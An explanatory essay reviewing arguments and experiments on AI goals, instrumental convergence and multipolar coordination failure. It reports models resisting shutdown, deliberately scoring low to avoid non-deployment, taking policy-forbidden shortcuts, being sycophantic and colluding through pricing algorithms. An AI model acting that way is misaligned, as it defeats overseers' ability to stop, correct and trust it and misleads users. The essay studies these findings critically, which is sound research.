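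Extra copper might help an agent bring about whichever outcome it chooses. Suppose that without the copper, the agent can make any one of three outcomes 50% likely, leaving 25% for each of the others. With the copper, it can raise its chosen outcome to 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others takes the copper, because it makes the agent's favorite outcome more likely.

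Relabelling lets us compare positions that lead to different outcomes. For example, a choice between x and y seems to give more power than being stuck with z, even though z isn't one of the options. But sometimes an extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have chosen the position even without it, which is why Tarsney gets only weak convergence from adding lotteries after relabelling.

These definitions cover several items on Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one lottery available, and Tarsney suggests that a living agent could get the same one by doing nothing, so survival doesn't narrow its range of lotteries. Free information doesn't narrow the range either, because the agent can ignore it. General resources such as money and energy may widen the range in every direction, though Tarsney admits that this is quite idealised and that most real choices involve trade-offs.

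Gallow had warned that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power is an ability to get what you want with no downside, it is valuable only in the sense that birthday candles with no downside are. Tarsney grants that the simplest results are elementary but thinks they are still informative because they imply, for example, that any agent with a preference would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to extend its range in every direction.

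### A veto and a push

Often neither of two options gives more power by any of these definitions. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could fix this. The proof uses two options, which we can call a veto and a push, in a case with four possible outcomes. The veto lets an agent rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The push lets the agent raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

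| Agent | Values of the four outcomes | Expected value of the veto | Expected value of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent takes the veto because it wants to avoid the one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent takes the push because it wants the one good outcome. More generally, an agent prefers the veto if its two middle outcomes are worth more in total than its best and worst.

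Tarsney's conditions allow a population made up almost entirely of either kind of agent. So whichever option we rank higher, nearly everyone in some possible population chooses the other, and calling it a tie would be wrong for both populations. Tarsney considers a measure that takes every set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give to that set, and averages the results. The veto and the push get the same score, so the measure doesn't help predict what either kind of agent will do.

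Under Gallow's assumptions, the agent is equally likely to choose either option. If we draw the four values independently from a bell curve, each easy-to-please goal is exactly as likely as its hard-to-please mirror image. But these assumptions add a claim about how goals are distributed, and Tarsney wanted to assume only what follows from ignorance.

### Close to absolute power

The problem shrinks when an option offers absolute power, the ability to guarantee any outcome. No agent can do better than that, whatever it wants. Both agents in the table would get 1, which is much more than the hard-to-please agent gets from the push and the same as the easy-to-please agent gets from the veto. Slightly less power is nearly as attractive. With the ability to make any outcome 97% likely, leaving 1% for each of the others, the easy-to-please agent would get 0.99 and the hard-to-please agent 0.97.

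Whether an agent would try to get such power depends on the risk and on what it already has. Suppose a failed attempt leads to the agent's worst outcome. A hard-to-please agent that could otherwise use the push would try if its chance of success were above 1/2. An easy-to-please agent with the veto would never try, because it is already certain to get something it likes.

Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is more informative about superhuman agents with a good chance of near-total control than about agents in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and can mean giving up a quiet private life. One agent can also gain power without others losing it. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, they all have absolute power over the toppings. They have to compete for power only if they want different things and won't defer to each other.

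### The route to an outcome

Although their conclusions differ, Gallow and Tarsney both find that random goals favour some positions with more options. Neither argues that real AI systems will have random goals or takes the results to show that catastrophe is likely. They disagree about survival and resources. Tarsney treats both as forms of power, while Gallow finds no general bias towards them.

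They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the route to an outcome. In Tarsney's model, an agent values an outcome equally however it gets there. Gallow counts each route as a separate world and draws each world's value independently. Dying and staying alive but doing nothing can therefore have the same value for Tarsney's agent, but they have unrelated values for Gallow's agent, Sia. Sia can't stay alive and still get what it would have had by dying, because a world in which it survives is a different world.

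In the copper example, Tarsney's agent is certain to take the copper. We can give Sia the same choice by defining a separate world, with its own normally distributed value, for each combination of whether Sia takes the copper, which of the three outcomes it aims at, and which one it gets. Sia's best plan then includes taking the copper only about 58% of the time. The figure is above half because plans that include taking the copper leave less to chance, and Sia has the bias toward such plans that Gallow identifies. But Sia's random preferences about how it reaches an outcome often outweigh this advantage.

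Tarsney leaves such preferences out of the proofs but suspects that they would rule out certainty without removing the tendency towards power, as they do here. Real agents probably fall between the two models, caring how they get the copper but not valuing every route independently. If training gave a system a strong objection to theft, its preferences about the route wouldn't be random, and we couldn't use either model to estimate how likely it was to steal the copper.

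## Measurements in language models

Gallow and Tarsney had to draw goals at random because nobody can inspect the goals of agents that don't exist yet. Language models already exist, so researchers can test them. These programs first learn to continue text, and developers then train them to answer questions and carry out tasks. Since 2024, researchers have tried to measure what the models prefer and what they will do to finish a task. These measurements bear on the systems people build, but not on whether a highly intelligent agent could have making paperclips as its goal.

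### Moral knowledge and moral behaviour

If intelligence and goals were statistically independent, more capable models would behave neither better nor worse than weaker ones. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Safetywashing*, although they set out to find which safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, calculated from a dozen tests in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score was the weighted combination of test results that varied most between models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and correlated the two rankings.

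More capable models tended to be better at recognising everyday moral considerations. The correlation between capability and scores on ETHICS, which tests this, was 0.82, about the same as between the maths sections of the two main American college entrance exams. However, more capable models also tended to behave worse on two other tests. Capability had correlations of between −0.46 and −0.53 with three scores from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that records how much power an AI player seeks and how much harm it does. The correlation was −0.67 for a test of sycophancy, the habit of giving users the answer they want to hear.

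These results count against statistical independence, which a correlation near zero would have supported. They also give no support to the hope that a superintelligence would be benevolent, since the more capable models were more sycophantic. They are consistent with Dung's professor, who understands ethics but has no inclination to act on it. But 26 models are a poor sample of possible minds. If the companies with the most computing power also trained their models hardest to please users, capability and sycophancy would rise together without either causing the other.

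Sycophancy persists in newer models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, let 20 of them choose which of two questions to answer. All 20 tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The pooled effect implies that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

### Preferences that agree with each other

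Ren and colleagues measured behaviour on particular tests. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for something more like a goal. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as getting a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and asked them to choose one from each pair. They presented each pair in both orders, then fitted a utility function to the answers.

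No utility function can fit circular preferences, like those of the driver who circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago. Random choices produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the rate was below 1% for the largest models. Utility functions fitted the preferences of more capable models better, and those preferences were also more similar from model to model.

The agreement is evidence against statistical independence, because high capability partly predicts a model's preferences. It somewhat resembles the "diagonality" that Taylor rejects. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models agree because they learned from much of the same text. If so, a developer with different data could build an equally capable model with different preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its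 political bias in situations the training had not covered. Developers can therefore change a model's preferences at least somewhat, which is roughly what Armstrong's claim about buildable agents requires, although changing political preferences is far from giving a model an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips.

Several of their results concern instrumental convergence. Models of all sizes moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI non-coercive power, while larger models were more averse to coercive power. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This resembles goal preservation but may not show it, since anyone who thinks that ending a war matters more than owning a parrot will think it bad if an influential adviser comes to believe the opposite.

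All of this relies on models' stated preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the exercise with seven recent models and four subjects (religions, animals, countries and policies). The fitted rankings correctly predicted about 94% of the choices not used in the fitting, but the paper reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behavior.

Wang and colleagues tried to close this gap by making models do the tasks they chose. More capable models again had stronger and more coherent preferences. The typical rank correlation between two models' preferences was 0.79 for kinds of question but only 0.5 to 0.6 for work from different industries, and some pairs of models hardly agreed. This suggests that the agreement between models that Mazeika and colleagues found may be weaker for the sort of work people will give to agents.

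Wang and colleagues also argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of the preferences. For example, models strongly favoured questions that invited the kind of text they produce when told to write whatever they like, and they disliked real-estate work. In the formal argument for orthogonality, the designer supplies the goal, but nobody seems to have deliberately given the models these preferences.

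### Consistent errors and random ones

Both of the theses about single agents assume that a capable system has a goal and sticks to it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by asking whether models fail in the same way each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

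Bias is the error of a model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is variance's share of the total error, which is squared bias plus variance. Suppose two models each get a fifth of their answers wrong. The first is always wrong on the same 20 questions out of 100 and always right on the rest, so all its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would show this pattern. The second has a 20% chance of getting any question wrong each time it answers. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04, its variance is 0.16, and its incoherence is 80%.

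Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questionnaires about AI risk, usually at least 30 times per question. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of its errors, even among attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

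Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate the steps of an algorithm that minimises a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. They conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

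This result can't confirm or refute any version of orthogonality, since an incoherent model has no clear final goal to pair with its intelligence. It could weaken the case for applying convergence to future systems, because Carlsmith's version requires an agent that sticks to its plans. But the measure compares separate attempts, so it doesn't test whether a model sticks to a plan within one attempt. A model that skillfully tried to seize control of a company in a random 2% of runs would have a squared bias of 0.0004 and a variance of 0.0196. The measure would count 98% of its error as incoherent, even though the model would still be dangerous to the company.

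Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge a more basic limit. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the training objectives matched what people wanted. If an objective is badly specified, as when programmers give a paperclip maker the wrong goal, the resulting error is bias. They worry that this bias would come to dominate as models improved and the other errors shrank.

One of their reasons for expecting incoherence is also weaker than the data. They argue that almost none of the possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal, so we shouldn't expect AI systems to do so without considerable effort. This counting argument has the same problem as a count of reward functions, which is that developers don't pick systems at random. Developers also put considerable effort into making agents that finish what they start.

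### Scoring convergent behaviour

The obvious way to measure convergence is to count how often models pursue the goals on Bostrom's list. Yufei He and colleagues built the benchmark InstrumentalEval in 2025 to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. A second model judges whether each response shows the behaviour, and the score is the percentage of scenarios in which it does.

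*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to follow one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The last stage was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding. If learning to pursue an objective makes a model seek convergent means, the rate should rise during this stage. The rate was 25% after training on example answers and 38% after training on preferred and rejected answers. It peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% by the end. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell, from 36% at the start to 22% at the end.

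In these models, more reinforcement learning did not consistently lead to more convergence. Alparslan and colleagues note that a maths problem gives a model little reason to gather resources or protect itself. Reinforcement learning on a year-long business project might have a different effect.

The percentages are shaky. A single scenario shifts the result by 1.3 percentage points, and when Alparslan and colleagues had a second model judge the same responses, the two judges agreed 69% of the time on average. At the peak they agreed on 55% of responses, when two judges who each said yes to a random 46% would agree on about half. Agreement rose to 88% at the end of training, but two judges who each said yes to a random 12% would agree 79% of the time, so much of the improvement could come from the judges saying yes less often.

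Prompt wording matters even more than training. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) ended every InstrumentalEval prompt with a short instruction telling the model either to put uninterrupted completion of its objective first and preserve its ability to act, or to be transparent and accept being overridden. Hoscilowicz tested both instructions on six versions of Qwen3, in two sizes, with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

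| Model | Rate with the ending that favours convergence | Rate with the ending that opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, before instruction training | 66% | 24% |
| 4B, trained to follow instructions | 72% | 4% |
| 4B, trained for long reasoning | 82% | 10% |
| 30B, before instruction training | 60% | 25% |
| 30B, trained to follow instructions | 82% | 3% |
| 30B, trained for long reasoning | 73% | 4% |

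The gaps are widest in models that developers trained further after pretraining. These models produce convergent behaviour when asked for it and mostly stop when asked not to. Among these models, larger ones were also slightly easier to restrain than smaller ones, although differences of a few points are weak evidence with so few scenarios. Hoscilowicz reads the results as evidence that capability need not make a model harder to control, but adds that a malicious operator could encourage the behaviour by reversing the prompt ending that a careful operator uses to restrain it.

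The table is harder to reconcile with the instrumental convergence thesis, which is about what an agent does without being told. The rates of 82% and 3% can't both be the model's tendency, since each describes its behaviour under a particular prompt. Any larger calculation that uses a misbehaviour rate therefore also depends on the prompt that produced it.

### Told to shut down

Studies of shutdown show the same sensitivity. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that they would be shut down if they continued. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told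 to comply even if the task suffered. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction was given priority over everything else.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model complied immediately in only 7% of 1,000 runs with the original wording. A warning that it must allow a shutdown raised this to 84%, and a clear statement that shutdown took priority over the maths raised it to 100%. Compliance stayed at 100% when researchers told the model that a newer one would replace it. These figures count pausing to save work as a failure to comply, so the other 93% of runs with the original wording did not necessarily involve sabotage.

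Thorstad concludes that the evidence for dangerous resistance is thin, because nothing harmful depended on the shutdown, the evidence comes from one study of one task, and most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. This is a fair answer to the claim that future systems will resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. But the results still give anyone who runs an agent a more modest reason for concern, since an operator who needs to stop it in a hurry may not have worded the instructions so carefully.

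### Acting a part, following orders or choosing a means

A model that resists shutdown might be doing so for at least three different reasons, one of which is that it is playing a role. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares language models to an accomplished actor who can improvise as a gangster or an autocrat, and criticises researchers for describing the performance as if it revealed the model's own beliefs and desires. Some test prompts all but ask for the behaviour being tested. One InstrumentalEval scenario puts the model in charge of a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, then asks it to include "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice", so a model that lists such steps is doing what the prompt asked.

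A model that seems to be protecting itself might also be following what it takes to be an instruction. Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh, in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026), examined a test in which a model reads that scoring above 50% in arithmetic will stop its developers from deploying it. DeepSeek R1 scored at or below 50% in 60.5% of runs. The prompt also said that the developers wanted to see whether they could deploy the model, and R1's reasoning often treated this as a request to do badly. When Kroiz and Singh made the developers' intention clearer, the rate fell to 4.2% for R1 and from 31.6% to zero for o3.

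The third possibility is means-end behaviour, in which the model acts as it does because the action would help it achieve something. Only this is evidence for instrumental convergence. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, makes the general point that a worrying action isn't enough to show that a model is misaligned, and proposes starting an investigation by listing the possible causes. The next step is to find changes to the test that would affect one cause and not the others:

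| Change to the test | Playing a role | Following an unclear instruction | Choosing a means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the drama with ordinary office work | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Say which instruction comes first | Little change | Disappears | Falls if the model also cares about obeying |
| Make the action useless for the task | Little change | Little change | Disappears |

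The middle row explains a disagreement about the DeepMind result. The researchers took full compliance under clear instructions as evidence that confusion had caused the resistance. They found more support in a control test, where Gemini complied every time, even with the original wording, if the order to shut down came after the maths was finished. A critic commenting on their post replied that the model may well have seen that staying on would help it finish, but given priority to a direct order. One of the researchers accepted a narrow version of convergence, in which the model protects this particular task, but saw no evidence of a general habit of self-preservation. The critic answered that the thesis had only ever described reasoning from a task to the need to stay on.

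Both have a point. The control test fits means-end behaviour very well, since a model with nothing left to do gains nothing by staying on. But in Carlsmith's terms, a clear order adds enough inhibition to outweigh the benefit of staying on, and the argument for catastrophe needs cases where it doesn't. There is also some sign of role-play. In a third of the runs where Gemini didn't comply immediately with the original wording, its reasoning included the idea that the shutdown message was possibly part of the puzzle.

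### Changing one thing at a time

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, built a benchmark around comparisons like those in the table. They gave ten models that were current in spring 2026 seven realistic office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which company policy usually forbade. Some shortcuts involved taking resources or avoiding shutdown, and others were just convenient. The prompts didn't mention the shortcut. Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program, rather than another model, judged each run by checking what had changed on the computer.

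Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Each condition had 210 runs, and the rates in six of them were:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| Same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |

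The last two rows are the best evidence in these studies that models choose means because those means are useful. Permission was the same in both, but the behaviour almost vanished when it no longer served the task. Dramatic language about the stakes made no difference, which counts against role-play as the main explanation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and judged that 83 were attempts to get the task done, and in 74 of these the model had tried the official procedure first. They found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users.

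Two Gemini models produced two-thirds of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none in 168 runs each, though that is compatible with a true rate of around 2%. Changing the wording helped here too, but less completely than in the shutdown tests. In a follow-up where the Gemini models faced a blocked procedure, a reminder of the policy cut the number of shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4.

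The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a much larger study on the same principle. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600,000 responses from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, where a model could do something its users would disapprove of. They independently varied twelve features of the situation. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent working out what would serve its goals. These included whether the action would succeed and whether someone was planning to replace the model. The other six, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text, should matter much less to such an agent.

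The study measured each feature's effect by how much it multiplied the odds of bad behaviour. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to about 50%. Strategic and non-strategic features predicted bad behaviour about equally well, and the strategic ones didn't matter more in more capable models. More capable models did seem more sensitive to a conflict between their goals and those of the people around them, though this varied a lot from model to model. Three of the four features with the largest effects were instructions: to pursue a goal, to avoid acting in ways people would disapprove of, and either to act independently or to ask first. A threat to replace the model was not among the four.

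This gives some support to convergence, since incentives did affect behaviour, but an ideal planner would have ignored most of the factors that influenced these models. Järviniemi and colleagues call their division of features into strategic and non-strategic a judgement call, so the "about equal" result depends partly on which six features they put in each group.

They prefer changes in a rate to the rate itself because researchers often have to work hard to get any bad behaviour at all. They typically saw none in their own first versions. But suppose a researcher adjusts a scenario that includes a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees the behaviour decline. The threat itself may not have mattered, because the researcher had searched for a version that worked, and almost any change would have made it work less well. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem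 by testing their adjustments on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only that a model uses means to an end, which, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say, doesn't establish convergence across different final goals. A direct test would be to train copies of one model to pursue very different final goals, put them in the same situation, and count how many chose the same means when it was useful and when it was useless. This would replace Gallow's and Tarsney's random draws with goals produced by training. The seven tasks in *Instrumental Choices* are a small step towards such a test, because they have different objectives and a shared structure. Three of them accounted for 85% of the shortcuts.

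## Coordination failure among many actors

Experiments on one model at a time can't show what happens when many AI systems, or the firms and states that use them, respond to each other. A group of AI systems can produce a terrible outcome even if each one does exactly what its owner wants. A coordination failure is an outcome that every actor likes less than an available alternative, but that they reach because each follows its own incentives.

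Whether an outcome fits this definition depends on whom we count as an actor. If two developers race and both gain while the public bears the risk, they have harmed other people rather than failed to coordinate with each other, and this calls for a different remedy.

### Dilemmas, stag hunts and plain conflict

In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither confessed than if both did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran an experiment with this kind of game in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make it easier to explain.

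The earlier example of two firms that could test their AI agents or rush them out has the same structure. The table compares one firm's payoffs in that game with its payoffs in two other games. The other firm faces the same payoffs.

| What the firms do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Plain conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rushes, its rival tests | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both test | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Both rush | 1 | 1 | 2 |
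| It tests, its rival rushes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm would still rush even if it were certain that its rival would test, so trust alone doesn't help. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a fine for rushing.

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. Here a firm does best by testing if its rival tests, and by rushing if its rival rushes. If p is the probability that the rival tests, testing has an expected payoff of 3p and rushing has one of 2p + (1 − p), so testing is better when p is above one half. Both firms may rush only because neither trusts the other to test. Letting each inspect the other's test results could solve the problem without fines.

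In the plain conflict, the two payoffs always add up to 4. Both firms rush, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma, but no agreement could make them both better off. An observer who saw only two firms rushing couldn't tell which of the three games they were playing.

### From pastures to Moloch

Three years after Olson's book on collective action, the ecologist Garrett Hardin published a short article in *Science* about herdsmen who share a pasture. Each gains the full income from an extra cow and bears only a fraction of the damage it does, so they keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this differs from the usual many-player dilemma, because the best outcome is not for everyone to hold back completely, which would waste the pasture. Likewise, developers who could coordinate perfectly might still build a lot of AI.

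In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) gives a numerical example. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste from all thousand wipes out the profits. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra waste, so every farmer has a reason to do so. Once more than 300 have switched off their filters, even the polluters earn less than $700.

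A voluntary pact runs into the same problem, because each farmer would rather be the one who doesn't sign. But if 500 farms sign and keep their word while the other 500 pollute, the signatories still earn $200 each, which is better than nothing.

Whether the farms filter without a pact depends on how many there are. Suppose the total damage to each farm stays at $1,000 a month, but fewer farms cause it. With three farms, each loses $333 a month from its own waste, which is more than a filter costs, so all three filter. With four, each loses only $250 from its own waste, so none of them does. This is Olson's exception for small groups. Leading AI developers are few, but they resemble the three farms only if each bears enough of the harm it causes.

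Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought multipolar scenarios into the discussion of AI, and Alexander published his essay later the same month. The essay takes the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In the general pattern Alexander describes, actors compete for one thing and can sacrifice something else they value to win it. Those who make the sacrifice do well, and the others copy them or disappear. In the end, the thing they sacrificed is gone and nobody is further ahead than before.

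The essay's examples are not all prisoner's dilemmas. In one, which builds on a remark of Bostrom's, a country's citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or fails to enforce the rule. Everyone hates the rule but obeys it. This is closer to a stag hunt, because if they all stopped at once, nobody would have a reason to start again.

Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and deliberate coordination have kept such traps in check, and that technology will weaken most of these restraints. For example, a plantation can't treat its workers too badly while it needs them, but coffee-picking robots would remove that limit. Alexander's solution is a single superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress all competition. This would end the coordination problem,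 but the outcome would then depend entirely on whether the superintelligence was aligned.

### Two problems with one name

People use "multipolar failure" for two different problems. One is a race, in which a few developers or states cut corners on safety because each wants to be first or fears what will happen if it isn't. Researchers use formal race models to try to estimate how much safety they would give up. The other problem begins once capable AI is in wide use, and human influence shrinks as many AI systems or automated firms compete with each other.

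Solving the race to develop AI wouldn't necessarily solve the problem of competition between firms that use it. A treaty could make every developer wait until its system passed strict tests, but firms would then compete just as hard using the systems that had passed. That competition could also involve most of the economy, whereas the race has a small number of identifiable participants.

### How competition could push people out

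The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a "production web" that develops roughly as follows:

1. Competing companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job, and firms that don't use it fall behind.
2. Mostly automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with each other until together they need nothing from anyone else.
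3. They replace their human workers and make deals too fast for regulators to follow.
4. Their products are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers are worse off.
5. People realise that the firms are not working towards human survival, but by then they depend on the firms and can't shut them down.
6. The firms use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

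Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of being bypassed, and both versions end the same way as the first. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it tends to continue whichever agents carry out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example, since someone can wander off or take the lead without changing where the group ends up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, adds that the structure of a market explains such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms. If that's right, fixing one company's AI would achieve little, because another company would take its place. But the three versions are weak evidence of robustness, since Critch chose how each one ended.

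Dan Hendrycks used evolutionary reasoning to reach a similar conclusion in 2023. AI systems differ from one another, and developers copy and build on the ones that do well in competition between companies and between armies. Systems that take over human jobs, gain influence or deceive people when it helps them will therefore tend to spread, even if nobody wants those traits. Hendrycks argues that selection generally favours selfish species, and that this could end in human extinction. However, the argument only holds if selfishness gives a system an advantage, which it may not. Farmers have bred dogs and cattle for tameness for thousands of years, and buyers who can recognise a deceptive system will select against it.

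Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, put more weight on why institutions serve people. People influence the economy, the state and culture deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions need them. Wages make up about 60% of US output and consumer spending about 70%, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who are willing to follow orders. Once AI can do the work, this second source of influence weakens. Part of the first weakens too, since people without wages have less to spend. AI also lets firms and states that already gain from harming people do so more efficiently.

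Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, having the state tax AI profits and share them out, would move the problem to the state, which would no longer depend on its citizens for money even though they depended on it for everything. They compare such a state to those that live off oil and can ignore their people. The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

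"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but no longer decide much, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts failures between AI systems by the systems' objectives and by whether we want them to cooperate.

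| Failure | The agents' goals | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | They choose actions that don't fit together |
| Conflict | Partly different | They miss an outcome that would help some and hurt none |
| Collusion | The same or partly different | They cooperate when we want them to compete |

Their "conflict" is very close to coordination failure as defined above. It excludes games like the plain conflict in the first table, where one side can gain only if the other loses.

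To illustrate miscoordination, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. For conflict, they cite a test in which 15 language models shared fishing grounds, pastures or a limit on pollution. Even the best model avoided destroying the resource only 54% of the time. For collusion, they cite German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 28% where two stations competed.

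The language models in these tests are now several generations old. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because a more capable agent may be better at pursuing the incentives that cause them. The petrol stations are the most useful case because they are real businesses that used simple algorithms.

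### Does anyone have to be misaligned?

Kulveit and colleagues say that society could drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions. The prisoner's dilemma shows how this could happen. If each firm gains by rushing, an AI that pursues exactly its firm's goals will rush too.

Getting from there to extinction is much harder. In Critch's story, the companies' real objectives are whatever their training on profitable business practices happened to produce, so the companies are misaligned in the ordinary sense. If each company's AI instead served its shareholders well, it would work as hard to protect the oxygen supply as to build factories, because shareholders need oxygen to live. It would also warn the board of the danger and seek a deal with the other companies.

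A defender of the story can answer that alignment comes in degrees and that competition gradually reduces it. A board might tell its AI to check in less often, because check-ins slow the company down and rival boards have already cut theirs. Each such decision makes the company a little less responsive to people. Every board would prefer that they all stop, but they fail to strike a bargain, and in this version of the story that failure causes the misalignment.

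The competitive pressure to stop looking after people or involving them in decisions depends on how much doing so slows growth. Suppose one group of firms grows by 10% a year and another by 9.9%, because it spends a little on keeping humans fed and safe. The first group would need about 760 years to double its size relative to the second. But if keeping humans involved in decisions halves a firm's growth to 5%, rivals still growing at 10% double their relative size in about 15 years. Feeding people may be cheap for a rich automated economy, but waiting for them to approve decisions could greatly slow its growth.

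This makes it fairly convincing that humans could lose control without any agent being misaligned, but much less convincing that they could go extinct that way. People who own nothing are an exception, because an AI that serves its owner faithfully may have no reason to look after anyone else.

### Can the actors get out?

People often escape prisoner's dilemmas. The two firms could sign a contract with a fine for rushing that is large enough to deter them both. The dilemma assumes that they can't make a binding agreement, which is often false within a country that has courts but closer to the truth between rival states. Competition law can also stop firms from making agreements that would benefit everyone.

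The prospect of future rounds could also give both firms a reason to test. A firm playing a strategy called GRIM tests until its rival rushes, then rushes forever. If δ is the probability of another round, two firms that play GRIM get 3/(1 − δ) each on average. A firm that rushes against GRIM gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ) on average. Testing is at least as good when δ is 1/3 or more. This condition is not demanding, but it fails if the firms expect the winner of this round to dominate for good, and GRIM is useless if neither firm can see what the other is doing. Repetition can also make things worse. In the fishing tests that Hammond and colleagues describe, when one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more themselves.

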